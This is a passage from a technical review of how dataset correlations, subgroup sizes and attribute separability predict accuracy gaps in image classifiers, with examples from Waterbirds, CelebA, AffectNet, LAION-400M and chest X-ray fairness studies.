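When the training data included a few counterexamples, adjusting the whole network raised accuracy in the worst subgroup by almost 27 points compared with no training. When the data included none, the same procedure lowered that accuracy by more than 28 points, because the network could rely on the background without being penalised during training.

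## How well does a measured correlation predict the accuracy gaps?

A dataset with a weaker correlation between label and attribute can have lower accuracy in its worst cell. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of this correlation, is 0.87 in Waterbirds and 0.31 in CelebA. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way in 2019, accuracy in the worst cell was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The CelebA figure comes from 180 test images of blond men, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is too small to account for the difference.

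The size of the smallest cell explains the accuracy gaps better than V does. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, and waterbirds on land make up 1.17% of Waterbirds. The two rare classes are also about equally lopsided, since 5.7% of blond people are men and 5.0% of waterbirds are on land. V is lower in CelebA because the common class is more balanced. People who are not blond include nearly as many men as women, while almost all landbirds are on land. This balance lowers V without giving a model any more examples of blond men. Ducher's Z, which measures the shortage in a single cell, is similar for the two groups, at −0.93 for waterbirds on land and −0.86 for blond men.

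Another common measure of a correlation's strength, the share of images that follow the expected pairing, fails in the same way. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studies image generators, describes this measure as the usual one. The share is 95% in Waterbirds and 55% in CelebA, which wrongly suggests that the correlation in CelebA would cause almost no accuracy gap.

Cell size doesn't fully explain the accuracy gaps either. CelebA has 1,387 blond men, while Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a network should learn more from the CelebA group. Hair colour may be harder to classify than bird type because blond shades into brown.

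### The same dataset with different training

The comparison between the two datasets also depends on how the models are trained. Sagawa and colleagues repeated ordinary training with a strong penalty on large weights, and again with early stopping, both of which keep a network from memorising its training images. The table shows accuracy in the test-set cell where it was lowest.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
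|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the training set | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |

With either change, Waterbirds becomes the worse of the two, as V would suggest. A network that cannot memorise the exceptions will misclassify some of them, and on Waterbirds the background predicts the label correctly so often that this adds few errors overall. V may therefore predict what a network learns early in training better than what it has learned by the end, although two datasets are not enough to establish this.

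*SegDebias* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a pretrained model, after ordinary training of a small add-on called an adapter. Average accuracy was above 94% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but accuracy in the worst cell was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 36.7% on CelebA. The original contrast between the two datasets therefore remains with this pretrained model, and it is larger.

Even within Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst cell varies widely with the choice of pretrained model. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images, on just the centre of each picture, where the birds tend to be. Accuracy in the worst cell was 78.7% for a version with 21 million parameters and 94.9% for one with 1.1 billion. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested six pretrained networks on a harder version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut besides the background. After ordinary training, accuracy in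 the worst cell ranged from 54.7% to 85.4%. It rose with scale and pretraining, but all six networks still used the shortcuts.

Some models make the same errors without any training on Waterbirds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives the accuracy of four CLIP models in each cell. The models recognised between 35% and 72% of landbirds on water, and between 41% and 71% of waterbirds on land. For two of the four, the worst cell was landbirds on water, which is not the smallest cell in the Waterbirds training set. The V of that training set could not have affected these models, so the correlation they learned must have come from their web data.

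Worst-cell accuracy also depends on how the text descriptions are worded. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, two untrained CLIP models scored 73.6% and 83.5% in the worst cell when the descriptions were about species, but only 32.8% and 34.5% when they mentioned habitat.

### Skewing one dataset in different ways

Comparing Waterbirds with CelebA changes the task, the images and the correlation all at once. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues changed only the correlation. They started from AffectNet, the collection of faces labelled by emotion:

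1. They discarded images until every emotion had equal numbers of women and men. They made a separate set with equal numbers from five racial groups, after dropping two groups that had too few images.
2. They skewed these balanced sets in three ways. For representational bias, they changed the share of women, or of White people, by the same amount in every emotion. For stereotypical bias in one class, they changed it only among happy faces. For stereotypical bias in two classes, they moved it in opposite directions among angry and sad faces.
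3. They used eleven levels of skew, from none of the target group to nothing but the target group, and repeated everything three times. With two attributes and three kinds of skew, this gave 198 datasets. All the datasets for one attribute had the same size and the same mix of emotions.
4. They trained a ResNet50 network on each dataset, tested it on AffectNet's original test images, and calculated seven measures of model bias.

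One of the seven measures, equal opportunity, is an accuracy gap between subgroups within each class:

gap = (1/|C|) × Σ_y max over groups a, b of |TPR_y^a − TPR_y^b|

Here |C| is the number of emotions, and TPR_y^a is the share of faces from group a showing emotion y that the model classifies correctly. If the model recognises 80% of angry men and 60% of angry women and has no gap for the other six emotions, the result is 0.20 / 7 ≈ 0.03.

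Dominguez-Catena and colleagues then checked whether the datasets with the highest statistics produced the most biased models. They calculated the rank correlations separately for gender and race and averaged them.

| Dataset statistic | Datasets compared | Rank correlation with model bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | All | Above 0.53 for all seven measures, 0.70 at most |
| DSAP score for stereotypical bias | All | Above 0.48 for all seven measures |
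| Scores for representational bias | All | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |
| Scores for representational bias | Only those with induced representational bias | Up to 0.83 |

V is therefore a useful but rough guide. Its highest correlation, 0.70, is with demographic parity, which compares how often a model predicts each emotion for each group. A model can show a large difference in these rates because it labels too many women as happy, so demographic parity is related to accuracy gaps but does not measure them directly.

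The near-zero correlations for representational bias are partly a result of the study design. In two thirds of the datasets, the researchers varied stereotypical bias, which affected the models more strongly and masked the effect of the groups' overall shares. When they looked only at the datasets with induced representational bias, one measure of model bias, overall disparity, followed it closely. Overall disparity is the average of how far each group falls short of the best-recognised group. Two of the other measures still showed almost no relation. A high rank correlation also doesn't imply a large effect, and the effect of representational bias was generally smaller.

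V also ranked some datasets in the wrong order. Skewing the gender balance of angry and sad faces usually produced more biased models than doing the same to happy faces, but V was lower. At the extreme, V is about 0.56 if every happy face is a woman's and the other emotions are balanced, but about 0.39 if every angry face is a woman's and every sad face a man's. V gives larger classes more weight, and happy faces make up 46% of the gender-balanced images, while angry and sad faces together make up 15%. Measures such as equal opportunity, by contrast, weight every emotion equally. The DSAP score also ranked the two kinds of skew in the wrong order.

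In an earlier experiment that looked only at gender, the same team found that models recognised the expressions of both genders fairly well even when the training set contained only one (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024, *Less can be more*). Stereotypical bias had a much stronger effect, mostly on the emotion whose gender mix the team had changed and sometimes on others. A single score for the whole dataset would not show which emotion was most affected.

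Both experiments compare versions of one dataset, so task difficulty and the visibility of gender hardly change, which favours V. V ranked these versions fairly well, but it failed to rank Waterbirds and CelebA, which differ in task difficulty and in how visible the group attribute is.

### Counting people in 400 million images

CLIP models learn from web collections that nobody designed around a particular set of classes. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how well the gender imbalances in one such collection predict the associations that models learn. LAION-400M contains about 400 million images with captions but no demographic labels, so the researchers had to add them:

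1. They used a detection model to draw boxes around people, which gave about 277 million boxes. They discarded those with a side shorter than 30 pixels, leaving about 200 million.
2. They had three vision-language models label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From these they chose 100,000, nearly all of them boxes on which all three models agreed.
3. They trained a classifier on most of the 100,000 boxes and applied it to the whole collection. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes they had held back, and on 90% to 95% of the images in two other datasets.
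4. They had two people check 648 images. The classifier and the checkers never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the checkers chose "unclear".

For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues found the captions containing the word and kept the images that showed only women or only men. The share showing women was their measure of dataset bias. They compared it with how closely a CLIP model associates the word c with pictures of women and of men:

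d(c) = [mean similarity of c to images of women − mean similarity of c to images of men] / standard deviation of the similarities

A straight line fitted to the dataset bias explained 71% of the variation in d(c) when the pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. Twelve CLIP models showed similar patterns. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated 100 pictures per word and calculated the share showing women. A straight line explained 64% of the variation in that share for one version of the model and 63% for another. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so this comparison assumes that LAION-5B and LAION-400M have similar imbalances.

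These relationships are strong for such simple counts. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links explain some of the remainder, since a word can pick up a gender association from other words that often appear with it. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images paired the words with people who were not White.

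An association does not necessarily produce an accuracy gap. If a CLIP model places "nurse" closer to pictures of women, it will tend to score "nurse" higher for any woman. Whether this causes mistakes depends on the other available labels and how clearly the picture shows the person's job.

### When models exaggerate the correlation

A good linear fit does not show whether a model copies the imbalance in its data or exaggerates it (bias amplification). Suppose that for some words, women make up 60% of the people pictured in the data and 70% in the generated pictures, while for other words they make up 70% in the data and 90% in the generated pictures. A straight line would fit perfectly, but the model would have doubled every departure from an even split.

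A classifier can amplify a correlation by choosing the most likely label. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds are on water, but if a classifier used only the background, 100% of the birds it labeled as waterbirds would be on water. In CelebA, a classifier that used only sex would label nobody as blond, so it would miss every blond person without exaggerating the pairing of blond hair with women.

Image generators can amplify an imbalance even though they do not have to choose one label. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes generators trained on CelebA, where 58.3% of the images show women. A base model produced women and men in nearly the same proportions as the data, while deeper models produced a larger share of women. These results do not show whether the models also amplified the correlation between sex and hair colour. The researchers did not report results for combinations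 of the two, because blond men are so rare that a meaningful result would have required generating millions of images.

Measuring amplification in a generator also requires labeling its images, and *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) notes that the classifiers used for this can amplify bias themselves. If a classifier tends to label long-haired men as women, a generator may appear to produce too many women even when it copies the data exactly. One remedy is to label real images with the same classifier and compare the two sets of labels.

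A captioning model can amplify a correlation in two directions. It might write "woman" because the image shows a kitchen, or mention a kitchen because the image shows a woman. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a measure that separates the two, because a single score cannot show which association needs fixing.

A network can also connect two attributes more closely than their labels suggest. *Attention IoU* (2025) compares maps of the image regions that a model uses for different CelebA attributes. The maps linked blond hair to the dataset's "Male" label in a way that they did not link wavy hair, and the labels alone did not show this difference.

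### Can the model tell the subgroups apart?

Animals vs. Plants has the same V as Waterbirds, but Bell and colleagues' linear classifiers could not predict its attribute from the images. Subgroup separability, medical researchers' term for how well a network can distinguish the subgroups, should therefore help predict accuracy gaps.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this by introducing errors into the labels. In each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled 25% of the ill people in one subgroup as healthy. This creates a small correlation between subgroup and label. For example, if 20% of each of two equally large subgroups are ill, the errors reduce the recorded share in one of them to 15%, which gives a Cramér's V of about 0.07.

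The expected effect follows from how a model combines what it knows about the two subgroups:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

Suppose an uncertain image would have a 60% chance of a positive label if all labels were correct, but a quarter of the positive images in one subgroup are mislabelled as healthy. In that subgroup, the chance falls to 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, so a model that recognises the subgroup will classify the image as healthy. A model that cannot distinguish this subgroup from another of equal size will use the average of 45% and 60%, which is 52.5%, and classify the image as ill.

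The AUC for recognising the subgroup ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the labelling errors caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either subgroup. Where it was higher, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled subgroup, while the other was mostly unaffected. Jones and colleagues found that models trained on the altered labels stored more information about the subgroup when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no such relationship.

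This supports the theory, but the combinations differed in more than separability. All six with an AUC above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 were photographs of skin or the retina, so the kind of image, the disease and the size of the dataset could explain some of the difference.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided much of this problem by using one collection of mammograms. Their networks classified breast tissue as dense or less dense. The separable subgroups were images from three manufacturers' scanners, and a network could tell these subgroups apart perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the same images at random into three pseudo-subgroups, which a network could not tell apart at all.

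They then relabelled images from 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories as less dense, in one subgroup at a time. The table shows how much of the mislabelled subgroup's dense tissue the networks recognised, judged by the original labels.

| Mislabelled subgroup | Share of images | No errors | Errors in training labels | Errors also in labels used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
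| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Stanley and colleagues set the threshold, the score above which a network classifies tissue as dense, so that the overall false positive rate on a separate set of images was 10%. When that set had correct labels, label errors in a small separable subgroup did much more damage than label errors in the random third. The networks had apparently learned to associate the wrong labels only with images from one manufacturer.

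The results changed when the separate set had the same errors as the training set. Errors in the random third lowered the true positive rate by a similar amount in all three random subgroups, so comparing them would have revealed no problem. Errors in the Hologic images lowered the rate to 51.8% for Hologic, but it stayed above 82% for the other two manufacturers. Subgroup size and how the threshold is set can therefore matter as much as whether a network can recognise the subgroup.

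### Does the size of a subgroup matter?

Accuracy gaps may also depend on each subgroup's share of the dataset, as distinct from its correlation with the label. Adding women to a dataset that contains few of them may or may not make a model more accurate for women. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that this depends on how differently a pretrained model represents women and men who have the same label.

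They measure the difference with the total variation distance, ε. It is 0 if the features of the two subgroups have the same distribution within each class, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Suppose two classifiers use the same features but learned from datasets with different subgroup shares. Alloula and colleagues prove that the difference between their accuracies on any one subgroup is limited:

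difference on the subgroup ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the two classifiers are equally accurate overall, their accuracies on women can differ by at most four percentage points. The limit is useful only when ε is small, because at 0.17 it would allow a difference of 34 points.

The researchers trained classifiers on chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits, using training sets of a fixed size in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on older people's chest X-rays was the same whether all or none of the training images were of older people. For skin lesions, leaving out one of the image sources lowered accuracy on images from that source by almost 10 points.

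The distance between the subgroups' features predicted these differences better than three common explanations, which were how rare a subgroup had been in the earlier training data, how badly the model had done on it, and how unequal its classes were. None of those three predicted the differences consistently. The link with distance also held when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch. When they changed the pretraining to bring the subgroups' features closer together, subgroup shares had less effect. This suggests that the distance is a cause of the effect, although the effect was small to begin with.

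Imaging attributes generally separated the features more than demographic ones did. Alloula and colleagues then adapted two large models pretrained on medical images to a new chest X-ray dataset. Balancing the new data by the angle or procedure of the X-ray raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference.

A correlation between gender and diagnosis could still be harmful, because the experiments changed how many women were in the dataset, not how much the share of ill people differed between women and men. The same distinction applies to the coloured digits. A network that had to tell even digits from odd ones did equally well on red digits whether or not it had trained on them. But if all the even digits in the training set had been red, the network could easily have used colour as a shortcut.

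### Attributes that predict the label equally well

The most direct way to find out what besides correlation strength affects the accuracy gaps is to keep that strength fixed and change the attribute. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast* with MRI scans of people with breast cancer. Each scan consists of many slices, and their networks had to distinguish slices that showed a tumour from those that did not.

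For each attribute, the researchers took all the slices with tumours from patients with one value of the attribute and all the slices without tumours from patients with another. For example, the slices with tumours came only from Caucasian patients and those without came only from Asian patients. Each attribute therefore predicted the label perfectly, with a V of 1. The researchers chose validation images from other patients in the same way, but tested the networks on randomly chosen patients. The results below are for a ResNet-50 network.

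| Attribute | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy on random patients |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the image was upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Before or after menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70% | 74% |
| None (medium-sized comparison set) | 75% | 77% |

When the magnet or the orientation was correlated with the class label, the network relied almost entirely on that shortcut and did little better than guessing without it. With ethnicity and menopause, it gained some accuracy from the correlation and lost some when the correlation was removed. The type of surgery gave no visible advantage, perhaps because the scans were taken before the operation. A vision transformer gave a similar ranking, with test accuracies of 52% to 55% for the magnet and orientation and 69% to 77% for the others.

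Won and colleagues could not see the difference between images from the weaker and stronger magnets, so human judgement would have been a poor guide to the risk. They repeated the experiments on these two strongest shortcuts with ten random selections of patients and got similar results. The training sets ranged from 4,974 images for ethnicity to 24,138 for orientation, so the order of the weaker attributes is less certain than the gap between them and the two strongest.

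### What would a better predictor include?

A calculation that predicts accuracy gaps would have to include both V and the size of each cell, especially whether any cell is empty. Removing the last minority images from Waterbirds raises V only from 0.87 to 1, but in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, doing so reduced a CLIP model's accuracy in the worst cell from 73.9% to 18.7%.

A predictor also needs to compare how clearly the image shows the attribute with how clearly it shows the class. Sagawa and colleagues varied this in their 2020 simulations by changing the ratio

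r = noise in the intended feature / noise in the spurious feature

where noise means variance. They kept 90% of the examples in the majority cells, so V stayed at 0.8. As r rose, large models relied more on the spurious feature and made more errors in the worst cell. Measuring how well a network can read the attribute, as the Data AUDIT procedure does, covers only half of this comparison. Someone also has to find out how well it can recognise the class when the attribute gives no help.

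A theorem by Holstege and colleagues shows how correlation and noise combine in a simple case. It concerns a linear classifier trained on whitened data, which means that the scale of a feature no longer matters. The classes are equally common, and there are more irrelevant noise features than examples. The intended feature has an average of 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the spurious one has an average of 1 or −1 depending on the attribute. Both have variance σ² around those averages. As the dataset grows, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the intended one approaches

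ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between label and attribute, which here equals V. With ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the spurious feature has 59% as much influence as the intended one. Halving the correlation to 0.4 reduces this to 22%. Keeping the correlation at 0.8 but reducing σ² to 0.01 reduces it to 2%. A strong correlation therefore has little effect when the intended feature is almost perfectly reliable.

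In ordinary training, the scale of the features also matters. Holstege and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of a ResNet-50 network and found that whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, although the images, the labels and V stayed the same. A predictor would therefore have to account for the pretrained network and the training method, or apply only to one combination of the two.

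A prediction of the accuracy gap also needs to specify where the model will be used, because the gap in overall accuracy between women and men depends on how common each class is among the women and among the men there. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on these class frequencies.

*Faces of Fairness* (2025), which studies facial expression recognition, recommends measuring bias in both the dataset and the trained model, because neither measurement can replace the other. To test a better predictor, researchers would need many datasets that differ in task, cell sizes and visibility of the attribute, as well as in correlation strength. The 198 AffectNet datasets share one task, and the breast MRI experiments all use a perfect correlation, so neither collection would be enough on its own.

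## Does the correlation cause the gap, and is it always a fault?

A correlation between an attribute and the label may not cause a model's lower accuracy on one subgroup, even if the model encodes information about that attribute. To find the cause, researchers have to change one factor and see whether the accuracy gap changes.

### An encoded attribute may go unused

A model encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's internal features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why encoding an attribute is weak evidence that the model uses it. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and reports disease when x₁ + x₂ is high. If race corresponds to x₁ − x₂, a new classifier could predict race from the same two numbers. But the sum can be high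 or low whatever the difference is, so race need not affect the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues tested this on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They froze a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. They then did the same with two networks that had never been trained on X-rays. The table shows the AUCs on CheXpert.

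| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race can be predicted as accurately from the features of a network trained on photographs as from those of the disease detector, even though the network trained on photographs cannot have learned to diagnose disease by race. A high AUC therefore shows only that the features retain information about race. An AUC near 0.5 would be more informative, because the last layer cannot use information that the features do not contain.

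### Balancing the test set

If a gap disappears when the test set changes and the model stays the same, the mix of test patients explains the gap. Glocker and colleagues examined the label "no finding", where a false positive means calling an ill patient healthy. They set one threshold for everyone so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test images to give the racial groups equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence, those rates fell to 20% and 21%.

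Age may explain part of the racial gap. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other patients, and the network's features grouped younger patients with "no finding". If age did contribute, balancing the test set hid the model's reliance on age without removing it.

The result was different for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients. After resampling, it detected 72% and 78%. The measured differences between the patients therefore do not explain this gap. Wrong labels could still explain it, since resampling does not correct them.

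Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images and found similar gaps, which they took as a sign that the test sets caused the gaps. For effusion, this is weak evidence, because both models could have learned the same correlation from their training sets. Effusion is less common among Black than White patients in both CheXpert (33% and 41%) and MIMIC-CXR (16% and 27%).

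*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 117 models for 13 chest X-ray findings. In MIMIC-CXR, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups, but the false positive rate did in 107 models, and the median difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 percentage points. In CheXpert, the false positive rate differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6 points. When the comparison was limited to patients from the same hospital and age band, X-rayed from the same direction, 88 models still showed significant differences.

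This pattern arises when the model separates ill from healthy patients about equally well in every group but gives one group higher scores overall, so a shared threshold flags more people in that group. Moving the threshold could then narrow the gap without retraining. However, the AUC result does not rule out real differences between groups, because a difference in MIMIC-CXR typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

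### Editing the image

Editing an image so that only the attribute changes rules out differences between patients as an explanation, because the patient is the same before and after. This works for small, separate objects, such as the laterality markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. Sex and age affect the whole image, so it is much harder to change them without also changing how the disease looks.

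In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which editing images failed to find the cause of the gap between the sexes. Researchers had altered the sex-specific regions of the X-rays and also resampled the data by sex, but neither reduced the gap. It disappeared when other researchers later balanced the data by chest drain. The edits were evidence against the anatomy of those regions as the cause, but not against other differences between men's and women's X-rays.

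If an edit changes the prediction, the model is responding to something the edit changed. Measuring how much of the accuracy gap this explains also requires comparing the gap before and after the edit.

### Changing the correlation and retraining

A more direct test is to change the correlation in the training data and see whether the gap changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age and effusion in ChestX-ray14, where patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than the others. They discarded images to create one version of the dataset with an 11.2-year difference and another with almost none.

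They measured unfairness with a number they call separation:

separation = ½ × (|β₁| + |β₀|)

Here β₁ is the change in the log odds of a positive prediction per year of age among patients who have the condition, and β₀ is the same change among patients who do not. A separation of 0 means that the rate of positive predictions does not rise or fall steadily with age in either group. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change in the odds of about 10.5% per decade, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

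Widening the age difference made the models much less fair. Balancing the ages made them fairer than the original models, with practically the same AUC (0.883 compared with 0.882). This is good evidence that the correlation caused much of the gap, although discarding images also changes which patients remain.

### The shortcut test

Retraining on altered data does not show whether the correlation acts through the model's encoding of age. Brown and colleagues therefore developed a second test, ShorT, which varies the encoding itself:

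1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, that share the same features.
2. Vary how the age output influences those features. A positive setting pushes the network to encode age, and a negative one pushes it to discard age. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and five random starts for each, which gave 125 models.
3. Freeze each model, train a new linear layer to predict age from its features, and record the average error in years. A larger error means weaker encoding.
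4. Calculate the separation of each model, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the separation. If it is negative, models that encode age more strongly are less fair, which indicates a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Age difference between classes | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
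| Effusion, difference widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, compared with other skin conditions | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The strength of the encoding was a poor predictor of fairness across datasets. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the widened data. The researchers convert these values to disparities of 1.6% and 47% per decade of age.

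Acne had by far the largest age difference, and the models were much less likely to recognise it in older patients. The test still found no significant shortcut, so Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. They may be right, but the result for effusion was only slightly different. The two correlations are −0.18 and −0.22, with p-values on either side of 0.05.

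The same test found that models that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert used race as a shortcut. Some of the altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The test has a weakness when the attribute is related to the disease. Removing information about age from the features may also remove signs of illness that are more common in older people. Fairness might then change because the model has become worse at its task, and the AUC limit of 0.8 only partly guards against this.

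### Fixes that fail at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, varying the task, attribute, training method and settings. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two subgroups in how often a model misses disease, and it was as large as 30% between age groups.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. For "no finding", the correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. It was 0.81 for age on cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race on effusion and 0.59 for sex on pneumothorax.

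Brown and colleagues found that encoding was a poor guide to fairness when they compared models trained on different datasets. This does not contradict the result from Yang and colleagues, who compared models trained on the same dataset. Within a single dataset with a strong correlation, both teams found that stronger encoding went with less fairness. The correlations Yang and colleagues report are still weaker evidence of cause than the shortcut test, because a training method that reduces encoding might also reduce the gap in some other way.

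Several methods reduced the gaps in MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUC. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other chest X-ray datasets. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUC on the other datasets, but models with small gaps on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

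The reason is that a move to new data can affect one subgroup more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

A "no finding" model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between the sexes on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it labelled healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. A fix applied during training equalises errors for one set of patients, but patients elsewhere can be very different. Effusion appears in 20% of images in MIMIC-CXR, 39% in CheXpert and 6% in PadChest. People over 80 account for 15% of images in MIMIC-CXR but 1% in ChestX-ray14.

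Models chosen for encoding the least demographic information had smaller gaps on new data than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. This suggests that reliance on demographic information is part of what fails to transfer.

### Does removing the attribute close the gap?

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute the whole argument that encoding an attribute leads to unequal accuracy. They used a linear formula to predict the features of six existing networks from an attribute, then subtracted that prediction from the features. They retrained a linear classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUC fell. They repeated this for 24 attributes and ten findings in MIMIC-CXR.

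| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average loss of AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The correlation in the data predicted these losses much better than the encoding did. The strength of the association between attribute and finding, measured by the log odds ratio, explained 51% of the variation in the losses. Adding the encoding explained less than one further percentage point.

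Removing race barely changed the average AUC gap between four racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap does not come from the classifier's linear use of race. However, there may have been little real gap to remove. Chance alone produces a difference between the best and worst of four groups, and Lotfinia and colleagues put its median at 0.046 in data from the same hospital. The subtraction also left nonlinear traces of race, which a fully retrained network might use. A small neural network could still predict race from them with an AUC of 0.91.

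### Rebalancing on the wrong attribute

A researcher who sees a performance gap between men and women might rebalance the training data by sex. Alloula and colleagues tested what happens when sex is not the cause of the gap. In one of their datasets, the label was effusion, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and each sex had equal numbers of people with and without effusion. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relied on pacemakers would therefore seem to work better for the first sex on data like its training set.

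Giving the sexes equal weight does not help, because the pacemaker still matches the label in 87.5% of cases overall. The exceptions, such as people with effusion and no pacemaker, need more weight.

Alloula and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure, from handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. The table uses the names from the X-ray example and shows averages over all four datasets and two rebalancing methods. The test data had no correlation between shortcut and label.

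| Groups used for rebalancing | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Accuracy gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by pacemaker and label helped the worse-off sex far more than balancing by sex did. The small losses from balancing by sex are within the variation between training runs. But across all the experiments, which included two other methods, grouping by sex reduced performance in 10 of 16 cases. The researchers knew which attribute to use because they had created the correlation, whereas with a real dataset someone would have to find that attribute first.

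### Should a model be allowed to use age?

Even if a model uses a demographic attribute and this widens the gap, people disagree about whether the use is a fault. One side argues that attributes such as age and sex carry real information about disease. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show what it costs to remove that information completely. If a model's features have the same distribution in two groups, it must predict disease equally often in both. Its error rates e₀ and e₁ then satisfy

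e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group that have the disease. If 30% of older and 10% of younger patients are ill, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images are.

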